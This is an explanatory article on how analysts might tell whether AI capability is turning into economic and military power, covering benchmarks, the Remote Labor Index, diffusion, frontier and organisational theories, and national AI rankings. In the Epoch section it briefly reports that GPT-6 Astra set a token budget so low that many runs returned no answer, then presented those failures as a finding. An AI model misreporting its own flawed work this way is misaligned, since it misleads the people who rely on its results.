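# How to tell whether AI capability is becoming military and economic power

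## The steps between an AI model's ability and a state's power

Governments regard artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national strength. Most comparisons between countries, especially between the United States and China, start with AI models, which are trained programs that write text and code, interpret images or carry out tasks on a computer. But building the world's best models makes a country richer, or its armed forces harder to beat, only if people use the models and their work turns out better than it would have otherwise. That can take years, and it may never happen. What would show that a lead in AI models has made a state richer or stronger?

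### From a model to power in five steps

*Capability* is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. *Deployment* means making the system available to people who could use it in their work. *Integration* means changing an organisation's work process so that it depends on the system, with staffing, rules and budgets to match. An *effect* is a change in output, cost, speed or losses that would not have happened without the system. *Power*, the last step, means a state's wealth and fighting strength for now. *Conversion* is the whole process from capability to power.

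An insurer's claims office illustrates the steps. In a trial on old claims, a model uses photographs of a dented car and a garage's estimate to arrive at roughly the payout that experienced staff had approved. This is capability, and an observer can see it in a test report. Deployment comes when the insurer buys licences and gives its claims handlers accounts. The evidence for it is a contract, the number of accounts and perhaps a log of who signs in. Integration shows up in documents such as a rule that lets the model settle small claims without a human signature, a rota that moves handlers to disputed cases, and a budget line for checking a sample of the model's decisions. A rough test of integration is to switch the system off for a day and see whether the office carries on much as before. If it does, the system hasn't been integrated. An effect would be a lower cost per settled claim,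 or a shorter wait for customers, with no rise in wrong payouts. One insurer's savings make no noticeable difference to a state, but if thousands of firms manage the same, the economy produces more per hour worked and the government has more to tax and borrow against.

An army supply depot might use a model to forecast which spare parts a brigade will need next month. The model has the ability if its forecasts are more accurate than the army's planning tables when tested on past records. It is deployed once it runs on the depot's secure network and supply staff have accounts and clearances. It is integrated once the depot orders and stocks parts by the forecasts, under stock rules rewritten for the purpose, with a named officer who can overrule them. The effect to look for is fewer vehicles standing idle for lack of a part, or the same number idle with less stock and fewer lorry journeys.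 This becomes power if the brigade can keep more vehicles in the field, for longer, than its opponent can. In *Engines of power*, a study of how electricity changed armed forces and how AI might change them, Ding and Dafoe warn that research on military innovation tends to focus on weapons. They point out that computers' ability to process large amounts of data matters for logistics and decryption as well as for targeting.

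Money and good technology often don't help with integration. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) gives two military cases in which the obstacle was an organisation that could plainly see the new capability but stood to lose something by adopting it. The US Air Force adopted intercontinental ballistic missiles, rather than relying on crewed bombers alone, only because of direct pressure from President Eisenhower. Many European states declined to copy Napoleon's mass army, even after his string of victories, because it threatened the hierarchy within their own forces.

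### What a benchmark score measures

Most published evidence about AI concerns capability, and most of that consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system completes correctly with the tools, time and budget the tester allows. It does not depend on whether the model is used after the test, or on which country's firms use it most.

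Benchmark scores also tend to overstate how useful a model is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test. The three work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. To measure usefulness more directly, they gave models the regular work of Epoch's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of that standard on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the amount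 of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models being tested.

Reaching 65% of the standard therefore doesn't save 65% of the labour, because somebody has to find the faults, and that can take nearly as long as doing the work. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

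Epoch does now partly automate one task, making basic charts, in its daily work. Hong and colleagues took this task out of the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. The change in how the office works is evidence of integration on a small scale, but measuring its effect would still require counting the hours that staff save.

### The Remote Labor Index

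*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) comes closest to linking test scores to economic value. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields that include architecture, animation, audio editing, product design and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the freelance marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of jobs they had already done. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the finished human work, along with the time and price the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200; a few cost more than $10,000.

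An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps using software tools, gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished product. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The main measure, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

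In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were cheaper projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, about 1.2% of the total value. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page of its developer, Anthropic. The page's benchmark table lists Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

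The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is very fast progress, but some of it comes from better tools and more spending rather than better models. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. At up to $150 a project, an agent isn't clearly a better deal than a freelancer at the median price of $200, particularly if the client has to check the result.

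The choice of judge can change a score as much as the choice of model. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human evaluators, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the humans. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave the newest ones pass rates that were far too high. This was partly because checking the work properly means opening a design file in professional software and inspecting it, which AI agents still did poorly.

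Even a perfect score would leave much work untested, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, teamwork, physical work, or results that take time to appear. A claims office does a lot of work with clients and in teams, and a depot depends on physical work.

The "automation rate" of 41.3% is the share of a fixed set of old projects that an agent could have done acceptably, not the share of freelance work that AI now does. Nobody bought the results, and the score would be the same for a country whose designers all use Fable 5.2 as for one that bans it. Anthropic's page adds some evidence of deployment, since it lists the price ($8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output) and the cloud services that sell access, but these don't show how many customers there are. To measure use, an analyst has to look at buyers and sellers. OpenAI's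 *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, does this and reports shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. These findings are evidence about a market rather than test performance, although a shift in demand doesn't by itself identify AI as the cause.

### What counts as power

"Power" can mean a state's resources, such as money, people, factories and weapons, or its ability to get results. Daniels and Chang use the second meaning, defining power as how capable a state is, relative to others, of achieving what it wants in international affairs. Resources are much easier to count, but they predict results only loosely. Daniels and Chang note that in 1938 Japan had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet it built a navy that challenged the American one in wartime.

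In *Assessing National Power in Asia*, Tellis treats material power as necessary but not sufficient for a state to get what it wants. In his account, resources become power through national performance, which consists of the relations between state and society and the state's capacity to act rationally in its strategy. RAND's handbook *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age* similarly divides national power into resources, performance and military capability. Within military capability, it lists "conversion capability" separately from strategic resources and combat proficiency. Theorists disagree about which resources matter most and how AI changes the list, but they agree that having resources doesn't guarantee that a state will achieve what it wants.

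The standard definition of military effectiveness comes from Millett, Murray and Watman, who in 1986 called it "the process by which armed forces convert resources into fighting power". By this definition, an army that doubles its spending on AI and fights no better has become less effective. A less effective army can still win through greater numbers. The Red Army beat Finland this way in 1940, with terrible losses, and few people would call it the more effective force.

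Ding and Dafoe treat military effectiveness as the counterpart of productivity in an economy, but say a new technology's impact on it is much harder to assess. Waste at the insurer eventually shows up in its accounts because it has customers, competitors and a price for what it sells, but the depot sells nothing, draws its money from a single budget, and may wait decades for the war that would test it.

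AI can therefore add to military power in two ways, and each needs its own evidence. It can enlarge the economy that pays for the armed forces, or it can help the forces get more from each soldier, vehicle and shell.

### Inputs, use and outcomes

Nobody can directly observe AI capability being converted into power, so analysts rely on indicators, which are quantities they can observe and treat as evidence of conversion. Input indicators measure what is available for conversion, such as chips, money, trained staff and the models themselves. Indicators of use measure what people do with these inputs. Outcome indicators measure the results the organisation cares about.

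| Kind of indicator | In the claims office | In the supply depot | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Spending on licences | Servers and software on the secure network | Purchases can sit idle |
| Use | Share of claims in which the model drafts the decision | Share of orders that follow the forecast | Heavy use can achieve little, or do harm |
| Outcome | Cost per settled claim | Share of vehicles idle for want of a part | Many other causes move the same number |

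The easiest figures to collect are the least useful for judging whether AI capability is becoming military or economic power. Governments and companies announce investments, but few publish how often staff follow a model's advice, and armies rarely disclose how many vehicles are out of action.

Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, compared a 2023 ranking of 193 governments' readiness for AI with four other sets of national data, covering matters such as digital public services and broadband, and found that the five agreed closely. They also followed countries from 2019 to 2023 and found that adopting a first national AI strategy had small and statistically uncertain effects on their measures of governance and diplomatic capacity. They conclude that readiness indicates latent capacity and doesn't automatically bring influence. The study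 is weak evidence that readiness has no effect on power, because the period was short and the outcomes it measured are only indirectly related to wealth or fighting strength. It does show that several input indicators can agree with one another without being informative about results.

### Why every conclusion needs a baseline

A baseline is the result to expect without AI. Suppose that the claims office took 12 days to settle an average claim before it adopted the model and takes 8 days a year later. It is tempting to credit the model with four days. But suppose too that the insurer has a similar office without the model, and that its average fell from 12 days to 10 over the same year, because the winter was mild and fewer claims came in. Then the baseline is 10 days, and the effect of the model is:

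(12 − 8) − (12 − 10) = 2 days

Weather accounted for half of the apparent gain. Even two days may be an overestimate if the insurer tried the model first in its best-run office, where times might have fallen faster anyway.

The same arithmetic works for the depot. Suppose the share of vehicles fit to drive rises from 70% to 82%, while the share at a comparable depot without the forecasts rises from 70% to 78% because the army bought more parts that year. The forecasts account for 4 of the 12 percentage points. A comparable depot is hard to find in wartime because the enemy doesn't attack depots equally.

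The right baseline depends on the claim. For a claim about capability, it can be a professional's work on the same brief, as in the Remote Labor Index. For a claim that use is growing, it is last year's answers to the same question from similar people. For a claim about military power, it has to include the opponent's gains from AI. If AI improves both sides' supply depots equally, both armies are better supplied but neither has gained an obvious advantage. A rival's gains matter less for wealth. If insurers in two rival countries both learn to settle claims at lower cost, both countries are richer.

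## How theories of national power decide which indicators matter

Suppose one country has the best AI models, while its rival has models a year older but uses them in far more factories, hospitals and supply depots. An analyst can't say which is converting AI into power faster without a theory of how technology makes a state strong, because different theories predict different early signs. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would start by counting the engineers in each country who can fit an existing model to a particular job. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research would start with the gap between the two countries' best models. Michael Horowitz, who studies why armed forces adopt some inventions and neglect others, would start with the two armies' budgets and their willingness to change how they work.

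### Diffusion: the spread of a technology decides

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that a country leads more by getting new technologies into wide use than by inventing them first, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). The theory concerns *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which most sectors use and whose benefits come through many later changes in how people work. Electricity did little for factories while one central engine still drove all their machines through shafts and belts. The gain came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, and when utilities built central generating stations.

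Every industry needs people who can work out changes like these, and Ding thinks the supply of such people largely determines how fast the changes happen. In a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he stresses a "wider base of average engineers" over star inventors. In his theory, a country with that base raises its productivity faster than its rivals for decades, becomes the leading economy, and then uses its wealth to pay for armed forces and influence.

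In most of Ding's historical cases, the figures that impressed people at the time pointed to the wrong industry or the wrong country. Cotton textiles grew fastest in Britain's industrial revolution, but Ding attributes Britain's lead over France and the Netherlands to the slow spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, and to mechanics and machinists with more technical knowledge than those abroad. Between about 1870 and 1914, Germany led in advanced chemical exports, but the United States took the lead in productivity by making sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods from interchangeable parts, with mechanical engineers trained at universities across the country.

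The Soviet Union did very well on research spending and science doctorates, and launched Sputnik, yet its planned economy failed to spread computers at scale. Japan won a large market share in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components, and reached about 90% of American total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) before it stalled in the 1990s. Ding blames a shortage of software engineers outside a few centres of excellence. Ding and Dafoe calculate that the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000–05.

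Ding relies on a handful of cases and knew how each one ended before choosing what to count. Ding also accepts that Japan's stall had other causes, including fiscal and monetary policy. But the Soviet case is good evidence that research spending and numbers of scientists can be misleading, and Ding applies the same reasoning to China, rating its capacity to spread technology well below its capacity to invent it.

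### How electricity reached armed forces

Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to war, using electricity as their test case. They expect a general-purpose technology to change armed forces through many applications rather than one decisive weapon, and to help them indirectly by making industry more productive. They expect these effects to take decades.

Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electric control of naval guns, not the electric rays of destruction that popular writers predicted in the 1890s. It also brought a huge indirect benefit by making American factories far more productive. They built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

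Radio took decades to spread through armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a "patchy global network". Germany's air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. In the civilian economy, American electrification took off only in the 1920s, about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

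Ding and Dafoe explain the differences between armed forces by the civilian industry each could draw on. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could earn about $100, so even a willing army struggled to keep its electricians. Russia's armed forces were willing to invest in electrical technology. They trained scientists, subsidised domestic firms and built electric mines that damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical components. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from their communications and captured 100,000 men.

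Russia was poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe checked whether it also lagged in submarines, a technology that needed only a narrow set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and in the Baltic its Bars class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15. They conclude that general backwardness probably doesn't explain the gap in electrification. The comparison is clever but weak, because it covers only one pair of countries and Russia depended on Germany for its submarines' engines.

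### What diffusion theory predicts by the end of 2028

If Ding is right about AI, the next two years should bring little visible change in national productivity or fighting strength, even in the country that eventually comes out ahead. The early signs would be ordinary colleges teaching people to adapt existing models, and AI use spreading beyond large firms to small and medium-sized ones. Armed forces would hire from the same pool of engineers as companies and accept commercial technical standards. The US Army accepted a commercial standard for electricity when it switched from direct current, which it had preferred, to the alternating current that civilian utilities supplied.

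Slow progress alone would only weakly support the theory, because anyone who thinks AI is not very useful also expects slow progress. The theory would be less plausible if a country made large gains across its economy without first building a broad base of skills, or if an army backed by a weak civilian AI industry caught up with the leaders in many uses of AI.

The timetable is the easiest part to dispute. Ding and Dafoe count from the early 2010s breakthroughs in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and calculate that the slow early period could last until around the 2050s if AI follows the same path as electricity. But electricity needed power stations, wiring and new factory layouts, while a firm can use an AI model over its existing internet connection. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Ding for ChinaTalk, similarly objected that the United States already has a nationally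 integrated economy and a venture capital industry looking for productivity gains. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that the wait for a productivity boost has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next.

They reply that people confuse rapid progress in a technology with rapid adoption of it. Most of the delay comes from training people and reorganising work, which are still necessary when the technology is available over the internet. This argument is persuasive for an insurer that has to rewrite its rules and retrain its claims handlers, but less so if AI systems can do the adapting themselves, because a shortage of human engineers would then no longer hold a country back.

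### The frontier: a lead in the best models compounds

The rival theory is that a lead in the best models grows by itself, because better models do more of the research that produces the next ones. Its proponents have mostly written about companies rather than states. Applied to states, the theory implies that the country with the leading developers will extend its lead, and that a rival can't compensate by using older models more widely.

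Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers would need from AI for progress to double. Capability depends on the compute that goes into training and on software improvements that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to supply half of a year's progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows at its old pace, software progress has to speed up by a factor *s*:

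½ + ½ × *s* = 2, so *s* = 3

Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling software progress takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

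The lead compounds if this extra research produces models that speed up research again. It stops compounding if experiments take too much compute, or if AI improves too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

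METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of benchmark scores. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks widen the range to between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

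Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This matters for the theory because if rivals could speed up by reading a report, part of the lead is knowledge that can leak, and a state would keep the lead only as long as its companies kept their secrets.

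METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate changed some forecasts. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish forecaster gave even odds of this happening before 2029.

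### OpenAI's task-completion figures

OpenAI measured how well AI agents do the work its researchers give them. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report on the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

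These figures come from real work, so they are better evidence of usefulness than benchmark results, but they don't measure the speed of research as a whole. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

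Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue against the forecasters. Naam finds that benchmark trends imply agents can complete tasks 33 times as long as the ones they actually complete inside OpenAI, at the same 80% success rate. For Google the ratio is 41. This gap is a serious problem for using benchmark trends to forecast useful work. It is less of a problem for METR's estimate, which concerns how fast models are improving rather than how long a task they can complete.

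### From a company's lead to a state's

METR measured capability by tracking how fast one company's models are improving on tests. OpenAI's figures go further because they cover the use of AI in one organisation's daily work, but showing an effect would require knowing how much research the same people would have done without the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, but faster progress at either gives the US a lead over China only if Chinese developers aren't speeding up as much. The US government also has to obtain the models and find uses for them before it can benefit from its companies' capabilities.

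The frontier theory makes a bolder prediction for the next two years than Ding's. It predicts that the best Chinese models will fall more months behind the best American ones. It also predicts that agents will finish a growing share of the research tasks that take people days or weeks, and will improve at the kinds of coding where they now mostly fail. If AI is doing most of the research at American companies at the end of 2028 and Chinese developers are no further behind, that would be strong evidence against the theory. So would a return to the earlier, slower rate of progress while agents took over more of the research.

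Ding's Soviet example is the obvious objection to the frontier theory, since a country can lead in research and still fail to get the results into its factories. The theory's defenders can answer that earlier technologies needed people to install them, while a sufficiently capable AI could do an engineer's work in every firm that lacked one. They can add that some advantages, such as a better weapon design, need only a few users. The first answer is mostly a forecast for now, because OpenAI's agents fail at three-quarters of the complex tasks in inference code, which is part of the software that delivers a model to its users.

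### Organisation: the ability to pay and to change decides

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that whether an armed force adopts a major innovation depends on whether it can pay for the innovation and change enough to use it. Horowitz calls this capacity to change "organisational capital", and a force has more of it if it defines its main task broadly, spends money on experiments and has been shaken up fairly recently. Expensive innovations that require little change favour rich states, while cheap but disruptive ones can favour newcomers because they have fewer established habits. The theory fits the case of the US Air Force, which was reluctant to adopt ballistic missiles even though it could easily afford them.

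Horowitz applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2018 article that Ding and Dafoe quote. If commercial firms drive progress and the algorithms that armed forces want resemble civilian ones, AI should spread to the world's militaries more quickly and narrow the gaps between them, including the one between the United States and China. Horowitz added that compute might cost so much that only the wealthiest countries could afford the most advanced systems. But if two rivals can both afford good models, the theory implies that the better organised force will get more from them.

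Ding and Dafoe accept that money and culture affect whether a force adopts a particular innovation. But they argue that a general-purpose technology brings hundreds of innovations, and that a strong civilian industry helps with all of them. They cite Russia, whose armed forces used every means they had to promote electrification and still fell behind, yet did fairly well with submarines. Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that military culture was the main obstacle.

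A defender of Horowitz could fairly reply that the army suffered the disaster at Tannenberg, while the submarines belonged to the navy. Two services can have very different officers and habits, so the comparison doesn't hold organisation constant. Ding and Dafoe's own history also includes a case that fits Horowitz's theory better. The US Navy could have adopted radio as early as 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. America's electrical industry was not the obstacle. Still, Russia's experience suggests that willingness isn't enough without suppliers and technicians, so an analyst should probably treat a civilian industry and an adaptable force as separate requirements.

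If organisation determines how well armies adopt AI, two armies with access to similar models should start to differ within two years. The more adaptable one would change its units' staffing, give named officers the authority to act on a model's output, and set aside money and training time for experiments. A published plan, such as the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, is only a statement of intent until units change in these ways. The theory would be weakened if rigid and flexible forces took up AI at the same rate, or if adoption followed the strength of each country's AI industry regardless of how adaptable its army was. Analysts have to judge how adaptable each force is before they look at its use of AI. Otherwise they will call a force adaptable because it adopted AI, and no result could count against the theory.

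The table gives the weight each theory puts on an indicator over the next two years.

| Indicator | Diffusion decides | The frontier decides | Organisation decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in months between two countries' best models | Little weight | Main early sign | Little weight if both armies can get good models |
| Share of AI research tasks that agents finish | Little weight | Early sign that a lead may compound | Little weight |
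| Number of engineers who can adapt existing models | Main early sign | Matters less as agents improve | Useful if the armed forces can recruit them |
| AI use in small and medium-sized firms | Early sign | Later sign | Little weight |
| Military units with new staffing, rules and budgets for AI | Useful if a strong civilian industry supports them | Later sign | Main early sign |
| Military spending on experiments with AI | Little weight | Little weight | Early sign |
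| National productivity growth | Little change expected yet | Could rise early if agents take over skilled work | Shows what a state can afford, not what its army can absorb |

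## What existing national AI rankings measure

A national AI ranking combines many indicators into a single score for each country. Its designers decide how much each indicator counts, and these weights imply a view of what makes a country powerful, even if nobody states it. Giving more weight to models and research favours the country at the frontier, while giving more weight to adoption favours the country where AI is used more widely. An analyst who quotes a ranking therefore relies on its designers' view of power as well as their data.

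### How a composite score is computed

Dollars, patents and percentages can't simply be added, so the designers first *normalise* them, which means converting them to a common scale. Stanford University's ranking uses the commonest method, according to the news site Aigazine. The lowest country on each indicator gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the rest fall in proportion:

normalised value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

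The designers then multiply each normalised value by a weight and add up the results. The weights sum to 1.

Northland and Southland are two invented countries in a ranking with two indicators. Across the ranked countries, private investment in AI ranges from zero to $50 billion, and the share of firms using AI ranges from 5% to 45%.

| | Northland | Southland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private AI investment | $45 billion, normalised to 90 | $20 billion, normalised to 40 |
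| Firms using AI | 17%, normalised to 30 | 33%, normalised to 70 |
| Score with 70% of the weight on investment | 72 | 49 |
| Score with 30% of the weight on investment | 48 | 61 |

Northland ranks well ahead under the first set of weights and behind under the second, though nothing in either country has changed. The order flips when investment's weight crosses about 44%.

The order can also change because of a third country. With equal weights, Northland leads 60 to 55. Suppose the third country, which invests the most, doubles its spending to $100 billion. Northland's investment score then falls from 90 to 45, Southland's falls from 40 to 20, and Southland leads 45 to 37.5.

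Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A country with plenty of electricity but no chips gets a middling average for computing, even though it can't run a data centre.

### The main rankings and their leaders

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures the size and activity of a country's AI research and industry. Tortoise Media, a British news company, measures similar things in its Global AI Index. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, scores how ready governments are to use AI in public services. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores how well prepared whole economies are for AI.

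| Index and latest edition | Components | Weighting | Leading places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, 2025 | 23 indicators in 7 groups | Default weights that users can change | US 78.6, China 36.95, India 21.59 |
| Tortoise, 2024 | 122 indicators in 7 groups | Fixed weights | US first, China second, Britain fourth |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | 69 indicators in 6 groups | Equal weights at each level (2024 edition) | US at or near the top, China well below second (2024 edition) |
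| IMF, 2023 | About 30 indicators in 4 groups | Simple average of the groups | US at or near the top, Estonia fifth, China well below second |

The Stanford scores come from NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*, and Tortoise's ranking of Britain in fourth place comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*. Harvard's Belfer Center also publishes a technology index, but a country's overall rank in it depends on semiconductors, biotechnology, space and quantum technology as well as AI.

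Stanford consulted a panel of experts when choosing its default weights, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). Letting users change the weights is valuable because anyone can check whether a result holds under a different theory of power, but the headlines all use the defaults.

A country can also change rank because the designers changed the index. Britain came third in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024). A year later, India took third place in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), which extended the data to 2024, cut the indicators from 42 to 23 and created a single group for talent. AI Spectrum India describes that group as closely aligned with India's strengths in skills and hiring. India may well have improved, but readers can't separate its progress from the effect of the new method using only the two published rankings.

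The US lead over China varies even more with the choice of index. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a news report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, covers an index by a Chinese state research institute and Peking University that scores 46 countries on 41 indicators. Its latest edition gives the US 78.44 and China 60.49. For 2024, the same year as Stanford's data, the gap was 19.96 points, compared with 41.65 in Stanford's index. The US ranks first and China second in both, so the order is fairly robust, but the size of the gap depends too much on the index to be quoted as the distance between the two countries.

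Dividing scores by population also changes the rankings. Luxembourg and Singapore overtake the US on Stanford's per-person scores, Aigazine reports. Tortoise publishes both kinds of score, calling total capacity "scale" and capacity relative to population and economy "intensity", according to the trade site Security Informed. Totals better indicate what a state could put into a war or a very large training run, while per-person figures come closer to measuring how widely a technology has spread, which is Ding's question.

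*The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade publication Fierce Network, ranks countries by the strength of the AI economy they are building, with an emphasis on factories, ports, hospitals and machines. China comes first with 96.0, South Korea second with 94.2, and the US isn't in the top eight. The index is weak evidence about China's economy, but it shows how easily a designer can produce a different winner by changing the question.

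### How far the rankings agree

*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compares seven indices: the four above, the OECD's index of digital development and two on AI governance. The average correlation between them is 0.33, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated.

The Stanford and Tortoise rankings agree closely, with a correlation of 0.88, as do the Oxford Insights and IMF rankings, at 0.93. The two pairs agree much less with each other, and the correlation between the IMF and Stanford rankings is only 0.32. Stanford and Tortoise mostly measure research and business activity, while Oxford Insights and the IMF mostly measure government and general economic conditions. China is second in the Stanford and Tortoise rankings but much lower in the other two. Estonia is fifth in the IMF ranking and 32nd in Tortoise's.

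Levy Yeyati also reports the gap between each country's best and worst rank, which is 4 places for the US, 31 for China and 61 for India. These gaps somewhat overstate how much the rankings disagree, because Stanford ranks 36 countries and the IMF ranks 174, so a country can place much lower in the IMF's ranking.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues found that government readiness agrees closely with other national data. Readiness indices already include online services and broadband quality, so some of their agreement with data on digital services and broadband comes from measuring the same things.

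### Few components measure use, and almost none measure results

Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* lists the components of several indices, so they can be sorted. Here "inputs" includes background conditions such as laws and public opinion.

| Index | Inputs | Closest to use | Results of using AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford (2024 list) | Papers, patents, models, investment, supercomputers, AI laws, social media posts | AI hiring, job postings and skills; applications built on large models | None |
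| Tortoise (groups) | Talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, government strategy | Commercial ecosystem | No group for them |
| Oxford Insights (2024 list) | AI strategy, regulation, research spending, broadband | Adoption of AI and related technologies | None |
| IMF | Schooling, internet access, tariffs, labour rules | Online transactions by mobile phone | None |

On a generous reading, five of Stanford's 42 indicators in 2024 were signs of AI use, and the other 37 were inputs. No indicator counted the firms that use AI, and none measured cost, output or speed. A job advertisement for an AI engineer suggests that a firm wants to use AI, but the firm could equally be building models to sell.

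Only one of the roughly 30 indicators in the IMF's index concerns AI directly, and it counts scientific publications and patents on frontier technologies. Others cover fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the postal service. These indicators may sensibly measure whether an economy can cope with change, but they can't show whether AI has had any effect.

Tortoise's "Implementation" group of components covers skilled practitioners and physical foundations such as computing power, so the label can mislead readers who take it to mean the use of AI.

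Equal weighting isn't as neutral as it sounds, either. Oxford Insights averages the indicators within each dimension, then the dimensions within each of three pillars, then the pillars. In the 2024 edition, a national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, which was one of four in the government pillar. Adoption of AI and related technologies was one of five indicators in its dimension, which was one of three in the infrastructure pillar. Their shares of the final score were:

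strategy: 1/3 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/12, or 8.3%

adoption: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/45, or 2.2%

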